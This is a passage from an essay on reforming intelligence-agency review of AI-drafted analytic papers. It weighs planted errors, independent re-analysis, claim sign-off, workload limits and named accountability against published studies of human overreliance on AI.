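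Analysts who open a source may still miss an error in the draft. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which 208 people judged factual claims with access to an AI's prediction and two evidence documents. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. Across all participants, people still agreed with the AI about 36 percent of the time when it was wrong. An analyst's initials beside a claim would usefully show that she had opened the report, but not that she had read it with the claim in mind.

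Claim-by-claim sign-off also does nothing about reports that the draft never cites. To catch those, the agency could have the analyst go through all forty Karsovia reports and record in a few words why each one did or didn't affect the judgment. Having to write an entry for the underground fuel would almost certainly make her notice it.

### Questions without the draft

A supervisor could question the analyst for fifteen minutes without letting her see the draft, asking what would change her mind and which report worries her most. This tests whether the judgment is her own, and it may bring out evidence and alternatives that the draft omits.

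No one seems to have tested this. The closest experiment is in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), where 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. Before they gave their verdict, on-screen questions required some participants to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some to do both, while the rest did neither.

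The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-acceptance most effectively, but this is true only in comparison with the what-if questions, where the group answering them had the highest rate of over-acceptance. No group accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the people who answered no questions, and one of the paper's adjusted analyses links the assumption questions to less accurate feedback. This is a poor result for on-screen prompts, though a supervisor, unlike a prompt, can follow up on a vague answer.

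The supervisor should also welcome "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment with 853 people. When participants had no AI advice and nothing at stake, they withheld judgment in 35 percent of their responses. With advice, that share fell to 1 percent, and correct answers fell from 27 to 7 percent. An analyst who has just read a fluent draft may be less willing to admit not knowing, so the supervisor will learn more by asking her questions before the analyst sees it.

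### Errors planted on purpose

An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many they find. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring how well people check AI by the rate at which they correct planted errors, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites work on "reliance drills". Neither paper reports a trial showing that planted errors make reviewers better.

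Suppose the agency plants 20 errors over several months and reviewers catch 14. The estimated catch rate for errors like these is 70 percent, but with so few errors the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, about 48 to 85 percent (Wilson method). The agency can't tell from this whether its reviewers are better than last year's, who caught 12. If it planted 80 errors and reviewers caught 56, the interval would narrow to about 59 to 79 percent.

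The share of planted errors that reviewers caught can also help estimate how many real errors they missed. If they found seven real errors in the same drafts, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about ten in total, of which they missed three. The ends of the range give between one and eight missed errors.

But real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. If reviewers catch only 35 percent of real errors, half the rate for planted ones, then the seven they found were out of about 20, and they missed about 13. The person planting errors will also naturally choose changes to the text, such as a wrong date or a stronger verb. Reviewers could catch all of those and still miss every omission. To test for omissions, the agency would have to remove an important report's contents from a finished draft and see whether anyone noticed.

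Choosing how often to plant errors is also difficult. Frequent planted errors keep reviewers suspicious, which may improve the papers but inflates the measured detection rate. A face-matching study, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found that the pattern of people's bias towards accepting a match changed in an experiment where mismatches were rare. If the agency plants an error in one draft in fifty, to resemble real work, it needs 1,000 drafts to plant 20. A supervisor who reads eight drafts a week would take about two and a half years to read that many, so the agency would have to pool its supervisors' results and would learn little about any one of them.

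Planting errors takes little time. The main danger is that one reaches the adviser, so someone outside the review chain has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that remain before release.

### A second analysis from scratch

A random sample of papers could go to a second analyst, who would get the forty reports and the adviser's question but not the draft. She would write her own key judgment, and the two analysts would then compare their reasons. Of all the changes, this is the most likely to expose omissions and a badly framed question, because the second analyst decides what matters without seeing the draft. She should work without the model, or at least with a different one, since the same model might leave out the same report twice.

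Having a second analyst repeat the work on a paper, so that the two versions can be compared, takes up to a week. A desk that publishes 200 papers a year and repeats one in twenty would get ten comparisons for perhaps ten weeks of work. Even if none of the ten revealed a serious omission, the true rate of such omissions could still be as high as 26 percent. The desk would need about 60 comparisons with no serious omissions to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 5 percent. The two analysts may also differ without either making an error. One may put the chance of a test at 30 percent and the other at 40 because they weigh a human source differently.

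The support for having people and an AI work separately and then combine their results is theoretical. In Siddique's model, three people and an AI who do this find 88 percent of hazards, only three points more than one engineer alone, because the model includes some blind spots that everyone shares. If this were done on a random sample, the main gain would be learning what the normal process misses.

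### Fewer drafts, and a name for each stage

Agencies could limit how much review work a supervisor takes on in a day. Measuring the limit in minutes would work better than counting drafts, because a one-paragraph update needs less attention than a long estimate. The limit would help with any error that a reviewer could find with more time, but the agency would have to publish fewer papers or hire more supervisors.

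No experiment here tested such a limit directly. The best evidence is the study of financial analysts, in which forecasts got worse after an AI tool arrived, mainly among analysts who were already overloaded. Siddique describes a "time compression ratchet" through which the pressure could build. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule, then shorten it again because the loss of quality doesn't show on the page. The NASA experiment offers some indirect support, because its researchers concluded that lower trust won't change what people do unless they also have time to act on it.

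An agency could also name an officer to answer for each stage. For the Karsovia paper, the analyst would answer for the likelihood, the supervisor for the check against sources, the mission manager for coordination, and the process owner for the tool and its version. Naming officers doesn't catch errors by itself, but it gives each officer a reason to look for them and lets the adviser know whom to call.

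The closest evidence comes from the experiment on "I don't know", in which people with AI advice withheld judgment 7 percent of the time when their answers could gain or lose them money, compared with 1 percent otherwise. They were also more likely to override the advice. The effect was real but small, and risking a career is different from risking a bonus. Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can monitor an AI's results across many more patients than one doctor can. Similarly, the process owner can monitor results across more papers than one analyst can. Each named officer also needs the power to stop the paper.

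### Standards for a faster service

Most of these changes slow a paper down, and many reformers think intelligence is already too slow. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies risk becoming obsolete without radical change. *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, in The Cipher Brief, argues that the problem is now what agencies can "prioritize, interpret, and act on" in time, rather than what they can collect. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published by the CIA, describes hypothetical teams of people and AI systems that revise their assessments continuously as new reports arrive. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners and published in The Cipher Brief, proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination altogether.

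Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes the most specific proposals for the standards. Its writer complains that ICD 203 puts relevance to the reader fifth among nine tradecraft standards, on the sixth of eight pages. The writer wants the standards to cover the data that goes into AI, the prompts and the choice of model, and wants agencies to build the standards into the tools. AI could then test competing hypotheses on a scale that used to take too much labour. These proposals are sensible, and many of them would help reviewers. The complaint about speed is weaker, since timeliness is already one of the directive's five main standards.

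Continuous revision is harder to combine with review. If the Karsovia assessment changes every hour, there is no settled draft for a supervisor to check or the analyst to sign. The agency would have to decide which changes need a person's review, for example any change that moves the likelihood into another band.

Critics of added checks worry that people will perform them without thinking. According to the same article, tradecraft can become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", and some graders who used ODNI's scale had a similar complaint. Siddique points out that two safety analyses can look identical even when an engineer reasoned through one and merely accepted the other from an AI. The NASA study and the experiment with evidence documents support this worry to some extent. A checkbox is probably the worst way to implement any of these changes. Planted errors and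 repeated analyses are harder to fake because they produce results that someone else can compare.

An agency could also replace weaker checks with better ones. For example, it could drop a third approval of a routine update by someone who won't open the sources, and use the time to redo a few papers from scratch.

### The changes in order of evidence

The table ranks the changes from strongest to weakest public evidence that they reduce errors. The order after the first two is a matter of judgment, because the evidence is mostly indirect.

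| Change | Main target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against, with no recommendation | Accepting a wrong judgment | A large gain when the AI was wrong in one trial; no gain in overall accuracy in another |
| Analyst judges first | Accepting a wrong judgment | One clear gain, one trial with no overall difference, and two failures |
| Claim-by-claim sign-off | Misread sources | Checking dictated notes worked well, but two studies of people checking AI text and claims were disappointing |
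| Limits on reviewers' workload | Anything a reviewer could find with more time | Indirect, from financial analysts |
| A named officer for each stage | Careless work at any stage | Indirect, from small effects of money |
| Planted errors | Unknown catch rates | Sound as a measurement; no trial of whether it improves review |
| Independent re-analysis of a sample | Omissions and framing | Theory only |
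| Questioning without the draft | Borrowed reasons and omissions | No direct test; questions on a screen didn't help |

The two changes aimed most directly at omissions, which ordinary review is worst at catching, are at the bottom of the table. An agency that waited for strong evidence would therefore adopt the changes that deal mostly with what is already in the draft. But re-analysis produces its own evidence, because after the first ten papers the Karsovia desk would at least know whether a second analyst had found anything like the missing fuel report.
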